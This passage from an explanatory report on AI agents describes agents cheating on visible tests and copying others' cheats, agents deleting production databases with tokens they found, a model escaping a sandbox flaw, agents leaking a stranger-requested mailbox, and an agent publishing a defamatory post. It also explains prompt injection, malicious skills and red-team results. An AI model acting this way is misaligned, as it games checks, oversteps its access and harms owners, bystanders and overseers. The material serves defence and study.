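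Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Agents in teams could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, which the harness had marked as accepted or rejected. The file was empty in the first round, but 33% of them still cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions that said code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Later, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

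Rejecting cheats gave limited protection in one experiment. A reviewer on the same model as the writers approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the next agents saw the rejected code in the file, and 34% of them cheated anyway. The reviewer didn't share the writers' failing. The cheats were visible in the code and broke a written rule, so the reviewer didn't need to know anything the writers didn't. Same-model review seems to work better for this kind of fault than for an error such as a misread date.

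Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, and the cheat also gives them a method that works when their honest attempts keep failing. The evidence supports both. Agents copied an accepted cheat far more often than a rejected one, but most still copied the rejected one when the program, rather than a reviewer, had labeled it.

The cheating carried over to new problems, at least within one conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on their next problem, where the file was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. Starting a new session for each task may help, as it does with an overfull context.

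Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw six neighbors' unlabeled code. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but it reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. In smaller teams, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat after a warning, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted the cheat.

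The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That ranking may not hold elsewhere, because in another study Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The rates also don't predict how often a real team of agents would cheat, because no honest solution could pass the test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

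A small team can apply the main lesson with little effort. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. The harness could also delete rejected code from the shared file so the next agent never reads it. Vaid hasn't yet tested whether that stops the copying.

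## An always-on personal assistant from end to end: OpenClaw

OpenClaw combines nearly all the parts described so far. It runs an agent loop built on Zechner's pi, acts through tools and skills, keeps its memory in files and can start subagents. Unlike most coding agents, it stays on all day and can start work without being asked.

### From a WhatsApp relay to a foundation

The project began on November 24, 2025, as Warelay, Steinberger's command-line tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. According to Willison, who traced its later names through the first line of its README, it became CLAWDIS on December 3, and by December 19 the README described it as a personal AI assistant. It became Clawdbot in early January 2026, Moltbot on January 27 and OpenClaw on January 30.

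The last two changes came as the project went viral. It had about 114,000 stars on GitHub at the end of January. By February 15, it had 196,000 stars and 10,000 commits from 600 contributors. That day, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and planned to hand OpenClaw to an independent foundation. According to OpenClaw, the foundation is now a nonprofit funded by donations and has no paid product. OpenClaw's README lists OpenAI as one of its sponsors.

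By July, OpenClaw had published 106 releases in 230 days. Then it published nothing for almost seven weeks, while a plan to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app grew into a rewrite of most of the system. Version 2.0, officially 2026.8.1, came out at the end of August. It contained more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 933 people, about half of all the pull requests the project had ever merged.

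Development has continued quickly. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1* (2026) included another 922 pull requests, OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) added full backups, and Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026) lists more release work on November 11.

### One message, step by step

The 2.0 announcement gives an example of a request that involves several services. The owner's brother asks on iMessage which iPad the owner bought for their father. Instead of looking for the receipt, the owner tells OpenClaw to find the answer and send it to the brother. Suppose the owner types this request in Telegram.

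The message goes to the Gateway, a long-running program that holds the connections to all the chat services. OpenClaw's *Gateway Architecture* specifies one Gateway per machine. The Gateway first checks who sent the message. On most channels, it sends strangers a pairing code and doesn't process their message, as OpenClaw's *Security* explains. The agent responds only in approved group chats, and usually only when someone mentions it.

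The Gateway then finds the session, or stored conversation, that the message belongs to. Group chats have their own sessions, so messages from a family group don't end up in the history of a private chat. Each session also has a queue, which GoDaddy says handles one request at a time, so that two messages sent in quick succession don't use the same history at once.

When the request's turn comes, OpenClaw chooses a model and builds its input from the system prompt, the skills, the workspace files and the session's history. The model searches the owner's email until it finds the receipt, then calls the messaging tool to write to the brother on iMessage. By default, this tool lets an agent write to other conversations and chat services. The model's final reply confirms that the brother has his answer. It goes to Telegram because the harness sends replies to the channel the request came from.

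The model therefore chose the first recipient and ordinary code chose the second, and either choice can be wrong. In February, release notes from OpenClaw (2026) described a fix for shared sessions, in which an open browser chat could capture replies meant for Discord. OpenClaw's *v2026.6.11* (2026), from the end of June, lists misplaced replies and stuck messages among the faults that made the software feel less dependable. A coding agent that runs in a terminal has only one place to reply, so it doesn't need this routing code.

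### A wake-up that nobody sent

OpenClaw also starts work on a timer called a heartbeat. According to OpenClaw, the default interval in July 2026 was 30 minutes, or an hour for people who signed in through Anthropic instead of using an API key.

Suppose the owner wants to know about anything important from the children's school. The owner could put this in `HEARTBEAT.md`:

```
tasks:
- name: school-mail
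  interval: 30m
  prompt: "Check for new email from the school. Report deadlines."
- name: calendar
  interval: 2h
  prompt: "Check whether tomorrow's meetings need preparation."
```

When the timer fires, OpenClaw skips the wake-up without calling the model if no task is due, the file is empty or the time is outside the hours the owner has set. If the session is busy, it tries again later. Otherwise it sends the due tasks to the model as a user message. A heartbeat normally runs in the main session, where the model can see the whole history, so the default prompt tells the model not to repeat old tasks from earlier chats.

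The model then searches the inbox. If it finds nothing that needs attention, it replies `HEARTBEAT_OK`, and the harness hides the reply. If homework is due tomorrow, the model writes an alert.

The owner may still not see the alert. By default, heartbeats don't deliver messages to chat apps, so the owner has to set a destination first. The harness also drops any reply that starts or ends with `HEARTBEAT_OK` if the rest is 300 characters or fewer. If the model writes "HEARTBEAT_OK, but the form for the school trip is due tomorrow", the owner gets no message. The model can avoid this by using a separate tool to specify whether to notify the owner.

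OpenClaw marks a task as done only after the run finishes normally. If the run crashes, the next heartbeat repeats the task, so a reminder to another parent may go out twice.

Heartbeats can also be expensive. OpenClaw estimates that a heartbeat sends about 100,000 tokens with the full conversation history, but only 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. At one model call every 30 minutes, heartbeats with the full history would send 4.8 million input tokens a day. Without caching, that would cost $38.40 a day at the Fable 5.2 price used earlier, compared with at most $1.92 for fresh sessions.

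An owner can save money by choosing a cheaper model for heartbeats, but OpenClaw warned in July that this model might stay in use afterward. If its context window is too small for the main session's history, the owner's next message causes an error. The owner may not know why, because the switch happened during a heartbeat that produced no visible message.

### What the workspace files are for

OpenClaw stores its standing instructions and notes in text files that the owner can read and edit. It doesn't send all of them to the model every time.

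| File | Contents | When it enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| `AGENTS.md` | Standing instructions and, since 2.0, notes on local tools | Ordinary runs and subagents |
| `USER.md` | Information about the owner | Ordinary runs, but not subagents by default |
| `MEMORY.md` | Notes the agent may need later | Ordinary runs, but not subagents by default |
| `HEARTBEAT.md` | The checklist for scheduled wake-ups | Heartbeats, and ordinary runs while heartbeats are on |

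OpenClaw (2026) introduced the limits for subagents in May. The limits keep personal information away from agents that don't need it, and they save tokens. But a subagent that books a restaurant has no record of the owner's nut allergy unless the main agent includes it in the task.

The cheapest heartbeat setting has a similar drawback because it leaves out every workspace file except `HEARTBEAT.md`. If the owner has written "never reply to the school without asking me" in `AGENTS.md`, the model won't receive that rule when it checks the school's email. The owner should repeat the rule in `HEARTBEAT.md` or, better, give the scheduled run no tool for sending email.

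The agent can also edit these files. An owner might ask it to add a daily calendar check to `HEARTBEAT.md`, for instance.

### Why this is harder than coding

A programmer using a coding agent is often there to interrupt it. In a February 2026 incident that Wang and colleagues later recreated, compaction dropped an instruction to wait for approval, and OpenClaw began clearing Summer Yue's inbox. Yue sent several stop orders from a phone, but they had no effect, and Yue had to run to the computer. At night or during a meeting, an owner might not have noticed until the agent had finished. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026) includes a fix for a form of compaction that ignored the Stop command.

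Faults in OpenClaw can also outlast the run that caused them, because its main session continues from one day to the next and its history may contain the cause of the problem. In a coding session, a programmer can close the session, restore the files with Git and start again. Until version 2026.9.1, a failed Office attachment could block later turns in the same OpenClaw conversation. Release notes reposted by Umbrel also describe scheduled turns that overwrote a session's routing data. A heartbeat that appeared to do nothing could therefore affect where a later message went.

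Usually, no test checks whether the assistant did its job. If it replies `HEARTBEAT_OK`, the inbox may contain nothing urgent, or the assistant may have missed something. The owner can find out only by reading the same email, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save.

Many people can also put text in front of the model, including everyone the owner has approved in a chat and everyone in an approved group. Anyone who knows the owner's email address can send a message that the agent will read, and it may contain a prompt injection, which is text that the model treats as an instruction from its user. A project's files can contain one too, but a programmer has more control over what goes into them than an email user has over an inbox.

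### What version 2.0 changed

Version 2.0 made OpenClaw easier to install. It detects the owner's existing AI subscriptions, API keys and local models, and the owner can finish the setup by talking to the agent. Several people can now join the same session and hand tasks to one another without losing the history. OpenClaw's own developers work this way.

The changes to storage matter more for reliability. Sessions and transcripts moved into SQLite, a small database system, and owners can create backup snapshots and verify them in advance. Version 2.0 also recovers sessions after the Gateway restarts. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026) also resumes some interrupted tasks automatically, which again risks repeating an action that had already gone through.

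Each approval request now has one lasting record, and the first valid answer settles it, so a request answered on a computer can't reopen when the owner's phone reconnects. OpenClaw also lists the permanent permissions of recurring automations, with the exact command each one may run, so the owner can find and remove a permission granted months earlier.

The agent can now recall relevant information from its other private conversations. Deleting a memory doesn't delete the conversation it came from, according to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026). The agent can also turn corrections and substantial pieces of work into proposed skills. This could stop it from repeating a mistake, but if a skill is based on a misunderstanding, the agent would make the same error each time it used the skill.

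OpenClaw had delayed the release partly to avoid breaking existing installations, but it didn't fully succeed. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) cites some users who reported smooth upgrades and others who reported broken gateways, lost automations or trouble signing in to their models. These are individual reports, so they don't show how common the problems were. A lost automation is especially hard to notice because the owner stops getting alerts, which also happens when there is nothing to report. The next month's release made the updater stop before a known problem could prevent a restart.

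### What OpenClaw counts as a security boundary

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* is unusually direct about which controls an owner can rely on against a hostile person.

| Control | Purpose | A boundary against hostile users? |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway login | Controls who can connect | Yes, but it doesn't separate the people inside |
| Sandbox | Limits what commands can reach | Yes, when the owner turns it on |
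| Separate gateways, ideally on separate machines | Keep people who don't trust each other apart | Yes |
| Approval prompts | Help the owner catch unwanted commands | No |
| Roles for teammates | Limit what each person can do in shared work | No |
| Session keys | Direct a message to the right conversation | No |
| Instructions to the model | Make misuse less likely | No |

In May, OpenClaw described its intended user as one trusted operator per gateway. It now also supports a team whose members trust one another, but it still doesn't support hostile users on the same gateway. Everyone who can message an agent can use that agent's tools. By default, agents without a sandbox can also read and search the sessions of every other agent on the gateway. If a family shares one gateway, a parent's agent may be able to read a teenager's private chats with another agent.

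Version 2.0 did not change the most important default, which is that sandboxing is off and commands run on the Gateway's machine without approval prompts, as OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* confirms. OpenClaw calls its defaults conservative, which is fair for the rules on who can message the agent but not for what the agent can do after it accepts a message. SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026) notes that users still have to secure their own installations.

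OpenClaw advises owners to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to limit the damage in advance. In line with this, it doesn't treat a prompt injection as a vulnerability unless the attack also gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox. This makes sense for sorting bug reports, but a default installation has no sandbox, so an attack that OpenClaw wouldn't classify as a vulnerability could still delete the owner's files.

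### Hermes Agent and NanoClaw

OpenClaw's main open-source rival is Hermes Agent, which the New York lab Nous Research launched in February 2026. Hermes has since passed OpenClaw in daily token use on OpenRouter, according to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*. That ranking is a poor measure of popularity, because an agent that uses more tokens for the same job ranks higher, and some users complain that Hermes does this.

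OpenClaw published a detailed comparison of itself and Hermes, based on the Hermes source code of August 27. The comparison comes from a competitor and includes no live tests, but it acknowledges some of Hermes's strengths.

OpenClaw and Hermes handle isolation similarly. Both can run commands in a separate environment, both trust everyone the owner has approved on a channel, and both run plugins inside the main program without a sandbox. They differ more in how they handle risky commands when nobody is there. Hermes flags some commands for review and, by default, refuses to run any that need approval in scheduled jobs. This seems a better default for unattended work than running commands without prompts, although it may cause a job to fail. Other unattended runs in Hermes can still approve flagged commands automatically.

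The two projects also handle email differently. Hermes checks that the sender is authorized and then opens a conversation in which the agent has its usual tools. OpenClaw passes incoming mail to an isolated session, which has a restricted set of tools if the user follows the setup guide. The restriction is essential because an isolated session with full tools could do as much damage as any other.

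OpenClaw's memory records which session a note came from, so an owner can remove everything from a particular conversation. Hermes's built-in memory doesn't record this. It also keeps no record of deletions, so the agent could save a deleted fact again. OpenClaw inferred this from the code and did not reproduce it. Hermes saves memories without asking by default, but owners can require approval.

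According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, Hermes sends a scheduled message, or heartbeat, to the chat where the owner set it up. This leaves less room for routing mistakes. If the agent was busy or switched off for several intervals, it runs one heartbeat instead of working through the backlog. Nous Research also provides an import tool for moving from OpenClaw to Hermes, which converts `MEMORY.md` and `USER.md` and copies the list of approved commands. That list is worth checking first, since it may contain permissions the user no longer wants.

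NanoClaw is a much smaller alternative to OpenClaw. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, was wary of running OpenClaw and liked that NanoClaw's core had only about 4,000 lines of code in February 2026. One person can read it all and check what it does. Firecrawl found that a fresh installation of OpenClaw took up more than 1 GB and included over 300 third-party packages. The two figures measure different things, and OpenClaw supports far more services, but nobody could review all of its code before installing it.

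NanoClaw also runs everything in containers by default, which keeps the agent away from most of the owner's files. But a container wouldn't have protected Yue's inbox, because the agent needed access to the email account to do its job.

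## Untrusted text and the limits of permission

An agent needs access to do its job, and anyone who can get the model to read their text may be able to use that access too. An outsider can plant an instruction in an email, a web page or a comment on a code project. This is called prompt injection, and NIST, the US standards agency, also calls it agent hijacking.

### One stream of text

The model receives the system prompt, the user's request and the tool results as one sequence of tokens. Labels mark where each part came from, and labs train their models to give more weight to the developer and the user, but this is a tendency that no rule in the model enforces. Words in a supplier's email influence the model's next action the same way words in the system prompt do.

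Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types part of a database command into a web form and a careless program pastes it into its own command. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the typed text separately, so that the database never runs the typed text. A language model has no separate channel for data. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks* (2026) cites a December 2025 warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that prompt injection may therefore never have an equally good fix, and defenders can at best make it rarer or less harmful. OpenAI admitted the same month that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

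Telling the model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document wouldn't work either. A coding agent often has to follow the installation steps in a project's README, and an assistant has to notice that the school wants a form back by Friday. The model has to judge which instructions serve its user, and attackers will write instructions that seem to serve the user.

Many developers confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into producing something its maker prohibits. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns that these developers may ignore prompt injection because they think it would mostly embarrass the lab, as a jailbreak does, even though a successful injection harms the agent's owner.

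### The lethal trifecta

Willison's trifecta consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read something private on an outsider's instructions and send it to that person. Here is how three common designs compare:

| Design | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | The mailbox | Every incoming message | Sending email |
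| Coding agent on a public project | Passwords and other projects on the same machine | Bug reports and code from strangers | The network, or a public code change |
| Read-only report writer | The sales database | None, unless it reads customer comments or the web | None, unless the report can load images or links from outside |

The email assistant has all three, and each is hard to give up. Without access to the mailbox, it can't look anything up. If it reads only messages from known contacts, it misses new customers, and a contact may still forward something malicious. The most practical choice is usually to let it write drafts but not send them. If it drafts 40 replies a day and the owner spends half a minute checking each one, the checking takes 20 minutes, and no replies go out overnight.

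The private data is usually the easiest element to remove from the coding agent. Because the code is public, the developer can give the agent a fresh machine that holds only this project and no passwords. The agent then can't deploy the program or run tests that need a private service. Cutting off the network instead would stop it from installing packages or looking up documentation. Developers can also assemble the full trifecta without noticing, because a single connector can supply all three elements. Willison describes an attack on one such connector, GitHub's MCP server, which could read public bug reports, open private projects and propose public code changes.

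The report writer is the safest of the three, but read-only access doesn't guarantee that data stays private. If the report can load an image from the web, the image's address can carry data out of the database. Adding web search, perhaps to compare competitors' prices, exposes the agent to untrusted pages and gives data another way out, because the search terms go to another company. The developer could run the search as a separate job without database access and have ordinary code put its results beside the sales figures, but then the agent couldn't look things up partway through its analysis.

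In *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, Bowley argues that people underestimate how much this restricts what agents can do. That seems right for the email assistant, because the safe version needs its owner to be involved in every message.

The trifecta describes theft, so breaking it doesn't prevent other damage. For example, an assistant that can't send email may still be able to delete it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses a broader test, which treats any agent as exposed if it can both read private data and act for its user. The three elements also don't have to occur in the same step. If an agent reads a malicious page in the morning and opens the customer records in the afternoon, the page's text may still be in its history or in a note it saved.

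### What each defence guarantees

A sandbox keeps the agent's commands away from files and programs outside it, whatever the model does, provided the sandbox has no flaw. During external testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in a sandbox and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. A sandbox also doesn't protect anything inside it, or any online account the agent can log in to.

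A network allowlist specifies the only addresses an agent may contact. It stops the agent from sending data straight to an attacker's server, but not from posting it on a permitted site where the attacker can read it. An agent that can reach only GitHub could still put a password in a public comment there. Following unexpected leads to new sites is much of a research agent's work, and an allowlist prevents this.

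Narrow credentials limit what a service will accept from the agent. If a key only allows the agent to read one calendar, the calendar service rejects an attempt to delete an event, even when an outsider fully controls what the model writes. The key doesn't prevent misuse of the access it grants, so the agent could still reveal where its owner will be on Thursday. Some services offer only a key that opens the whole account.

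A developer can also separate the part of the agent that reads from the part that acts. In the invoice agent, one model with no tools would read the attachment and return only a supplier from a fixed list, an amount and a date. Code would check the format, and the part that files invoices would never receive the attachment. An outsider then can't pass new instructions to the acting part, because the three fields can't hold them, but the amount may still be false. The protection weakens if the reading model can return a free-text summary, which may repeat the planted instruction. This design suits invoices, whose fields the developer knows in advance, but not a request such as "do what my accountant suggests in this email".

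Willison points to research on building such protections into an application, but those protections don't help someone who connects ready-made tools to a ready-made agent. That person has no vendor to fix the combination, and Willison advises avoiding the trifecta altogether.

Labs train models to resist injections, and filters inspect text before the model acts on it. Both make attacks succeed less often, but neither guarantees protection. Some vendors advertise that their filter catches 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

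Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated with small changes. Filters can also disrupt legitimate work by blocking harmless text.

Some attacks contain nothing for a filter to detect. In August 2026, Willison discussed one in which the harm came from how the agent's environment behaved, without the model ever following an instruction from the malicious website.

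### How often injections still succeed

The strongest models now resist most known attacks. Saban (2026) notes in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* that recent papers reported attack success rates of 42 to 98%, but that these figures come largely from retired models and the weakest model in each test. Saban's handwritten attacks failed in all 140 multi-step browser attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

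Skilled people who make many attempts do better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded. At least some succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The security company Gray Swan built a benchmark from attacks in such competitions. The benchmark measures how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. The table combines results from Anthropic's system card, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which covers Gray Swan's December 2026 results, and PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which tests long office tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio.

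| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, September, 15 attempts | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Gray Swan, September, 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Gray Swan, September, 15 attempts | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| Gray Swan, December, 15 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| Gray Swan, December, 15 attempts | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% |
| FrontierBreach, 5 attempts | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
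| FrontierBreach, 5 attempts | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| FrontierBreach, 5 attempts | Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| FrontierBreach, 5 attempts | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% |
| FrontierBreach, 5 attempts | Grok 4.5 | 91.4% |

The choice of model matters a great deal. Nemotron and Kimi both have downloadable weights, and Gray Swan found such models generally more vulnerable. A team that switches to one to save money may therefore take on much more risk. PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks, which gives it a reason to design a test that models fail.

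Small differences between models mean little, because the scores change with the test. In July, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) cited a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, the results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the same model scored 4.8%. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the newer model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test.

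Benchmarks of known attacks also leave out attackers who adapt. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each of those scenarios. It succeeded in 56.9% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, and in 12.8% when Anthropic turned on its injection filters. Even with the filters, it succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Real attackers usually can't practice on the exact system they want to attack, so these results are closer to a worst case than a forecast of real attacks.

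All the successful attacks in that test went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter sends suspicious requests to that model instead of Fable 5.1, which resisted the attack in all 2,826 requests it answered. A small team can create the same weakness by routing easy emails to a cheap model, because an attacker can then reach that model by writing an email that looks easy.

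The best result comes from browser tests of Anthropic's own product. Without safeguards, 2.6% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded. With auto mode, which adds a filter on incoming text and a check on outgoing actions, none succeeded in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. If the scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable ones could still be as high as 2.7%. Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how auto mode would fare against someone trying to defeat it.

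### Agents of Chaos

Some agents will follow a stranger's direct request, so an outsider doesn't always need to hide an instruction in a document. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied this with six OpenClaw agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an email account, access to the group chat service Discord, and its own virtual machine, on which it could run any command. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

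The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. The two Claude agents listed and transferred files for a researcher who had no authority over them. One of the Kimi agents gave a researcher who claimed to be in a hurry a list of 124 emails with their senders and subjects, most of which had nothing to do with that person. It then gave them the full text of nine unrelated emails.

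Another agent responded to how a request was worded rather than to who was asking. It refused to give a researcher a Social Security number that the team had planted in its owner's mailbox. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it, including the number and bank details.

Outsiders could also use up an owner's resources. About ten emails with large attachments stopped one mail server from working. Two agents that a researcher had told to answer each other kept talking for at least nine days. This used only about 60,000 tokens, less than a dollar's worth of input at the Fable 5.2 price, but one of the agents also set up a recurring job with no end date. In another case, an agent had violated people's privacy by publishing their names, and a researcher kept accusing it of this. The agent deleted parts of its memory and agreed to leave the server, but its owner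 then told it to stay.

The agents resisted some attempts. For example, they refused to help forge an email, and one noticed when a researcher in the same chat channel took on the owner's display name. Shapira and colleagues still list identity spoofing among the weaknesses they found. They wanted to establish that such failures happen and did not try to estimate how often. They also placed no restrictions on the agents' tools, and they let strangers talk to agents that OpenClaw designed for one trusted operator. A careful owner could have prevented some of the failures by changing the settings. But letting strangers contact the agents was realistic, since most people who use email get messages from strangers.

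A better model might refuse more of these requests, but it would still have to infer from text who has authority. Code can check the sender's account ID, which is harder to fake than a display name, and start a separate session for anyone other than the owner. If that session has no tool for reading the mailbox, the agent can't give away 124 emails.

### Skills written by strangers

Installing a skill that someone else wrote carries a supply-chain risk, the risk that comes with using any outside component, such as a software library. But a skill can do harm without any malicious code. It consists of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow, so a harmful instruction doesn't have to be disguised as the user's words.

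Saban tested the same models against malicious skills in a coding benchmark, and in the worst case the attacks succeeded 100% of the time. This rate measures what happens after someone installs a malicious skill, not how common such skills are in marketplaces. Saban concludes that labs have protected their models mainly in the browser, where researchers have concentrated their attacks. A low attack success rate in a browser test is therefore little evidence that a downloaded skill is safe.

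In early 2026, OpenClaw's marketplace accepted skills without requiring a code review, so checking them was up to agent owners. An owner can read a skill's instructions and scripts before installing it and keep a private copy, so that a later update can't change it unnoticed. Reading isn't enough if a script downloads more code when it runs, so a new skill should first run in a sandbox that holds no passwords.

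### Builders who accept the risk

OpenClaw's security documentation says that no setup is perfectly secure. It advises owners to decide deliberately who can talk to the agent and what it can reach, and to start with the least access the job needs. But OpenClaw runs commands without a sandbox by default, so owners have to apply this advice themselves.

When Zechner published pi in 2025, he gave it no permission prompts because he thought they offered little protection once an agent could write and run code. He argued that cutting off the network would stop data theft but leave the agent mostly useless. Anyone uncomfortable with this could run pi in a container. This is a reasonable trade for a programmer working on one project, provided the container holds nothing worth stealing.

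Anthropic relies more on its filters. It has made auto mode the default in Claude Code, which Willison takes as a sign that the company has great confidence in the mode. Fewer interruptions make the agent more useful, and people who see too many approval prompts may stop reading them. But in auto mode, a classifier partly determines whether an action is allowed, and it can make mistakes.

Owners can accept a risk to their own files, especially if they have backups, but they can't accept it on behalf of everyone who has written to them. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent disclosed emails, one of which contained a secret about another researcher, who had no say in how the owner set up the agent.

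## Damage without an attacker: overreach, false reports and cheating

An agent can also do serious damage when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Suppose the invoice agent's owner asks it only to file an invoice, but it finds two folders for Hartley Plumbing and deletes one as a duplicate. This is overreach, because the agent did more than the task required. If it reports filing 40 invoices when it filed only 38, it has made a false report. If the harness counts an invoice as filed once a file with the right name exists, the agent could save an empty file under that name. This is cheating, also called reward hacking, because the result passes the check but defeats its purpose.

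Overreach, false reports and cheating need different safeguards. Narrowing an agent's access limits overreach but doesn't make its reports true, and the agent may cheat on a check that catches false reports.

### Doing more than the task required

Overreach probably has two causes. Instructions usually state a goal and leave out limits that a human colleague would take for granted. Labs also train models by rewarding them for finishing tasks, which may teach them to get past an obstacle when they should stop and ask. The incidents below fit this explanation, but they don't test it.

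*You'll need nerves of steel to work with AI agents* (Orchid, 2026) gives a small example. Orchid spent more than 100 hours with Composer 2.5, a fast and cheap model in the code editor Cursor. When Orchid asked why a certain function was there, the agent agreed that it wasn't needed, deleted it and changed many files. When Orchid asked why it had done that, the agent put the function back. It had treated both questions as requests for a change. Orchid now turns off agent mode before asking anything, or tells the agent not to delete anything.

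A similar mistake did far more damage to PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, came across a mismatch in login credentials during a routine task. According to the founder, Jer Crane, quoted by Raj in *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*, the agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway accepted it for the deletion too. One call deleted the production database and the backups stored with it.

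According to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, customers lost reservations and new signups, and some couldn't find records for people who had come to pick up a car.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. A token limited to managing domains would have stopped it, and a confirmation step at Railway might have too. Separate backups would have limited the loss. Crane blames an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it makes them safe, but PocketOS had also left the token where the agent could read it. The published story relies mainly on Crane's account.

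In July 2025, another agent, made by the coding platform Replit, deleted the production database of the startup SaaStr. Raj also mentions a Cursor agent that deleted files and shut down running programs in December 2025, after its user had told it not to run anything. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"), reports that in July 2026 a newer model, Claude Opus 5, destroyed data in a developer's production system after confusing it with the test system, and that backups saved only part of the data. Better models may make such mistakes less often, but an agent that can delete the live database can still cause serious damage with a single mistake.

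### Five hundred messages

In late January 2026, the software engineer Chris Boyd set up OpenClaw to email him a news digest at 5:30 every morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and also messaged random contacts, Bloomberg reported.

Boyd had in effect permitted the agent to message anyone, any number of times. The messaging tool lacked a limit, such as ten messages an hour to two approved people, which would have worked whatever caused the repeated messages. Bloomberg's account doesn't establish whether the model issued a separate request for each message or a fault in the harness repeated one request.

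Boyd and Steinberger also disagree about who was at fault. Boyd called the software dangerous and patched his own copy. Steinberger answered that it wasn't finished and that the main security breaches came from users who hadn't read the guidelines. He said he had made it for "tech savvy people" who understand the risks, a group that seems to include Boyd, who is a software engineer.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

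Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. The project had received so many poor AI-written contributions that it required any new code to involve a human who understood the changes. In February 2026, Shambaugh used this policy to reject a code change from an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun.

The agent then researched the maintainer, Shambaugh, and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), Shambaugh writes that the post presented invented details as fact.

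The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional", but kept it running for six days after the attack.

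`SOUL.md`, the file that defined the agent's personality, described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained the line "Don't stand down." It also contained an instruction not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared.

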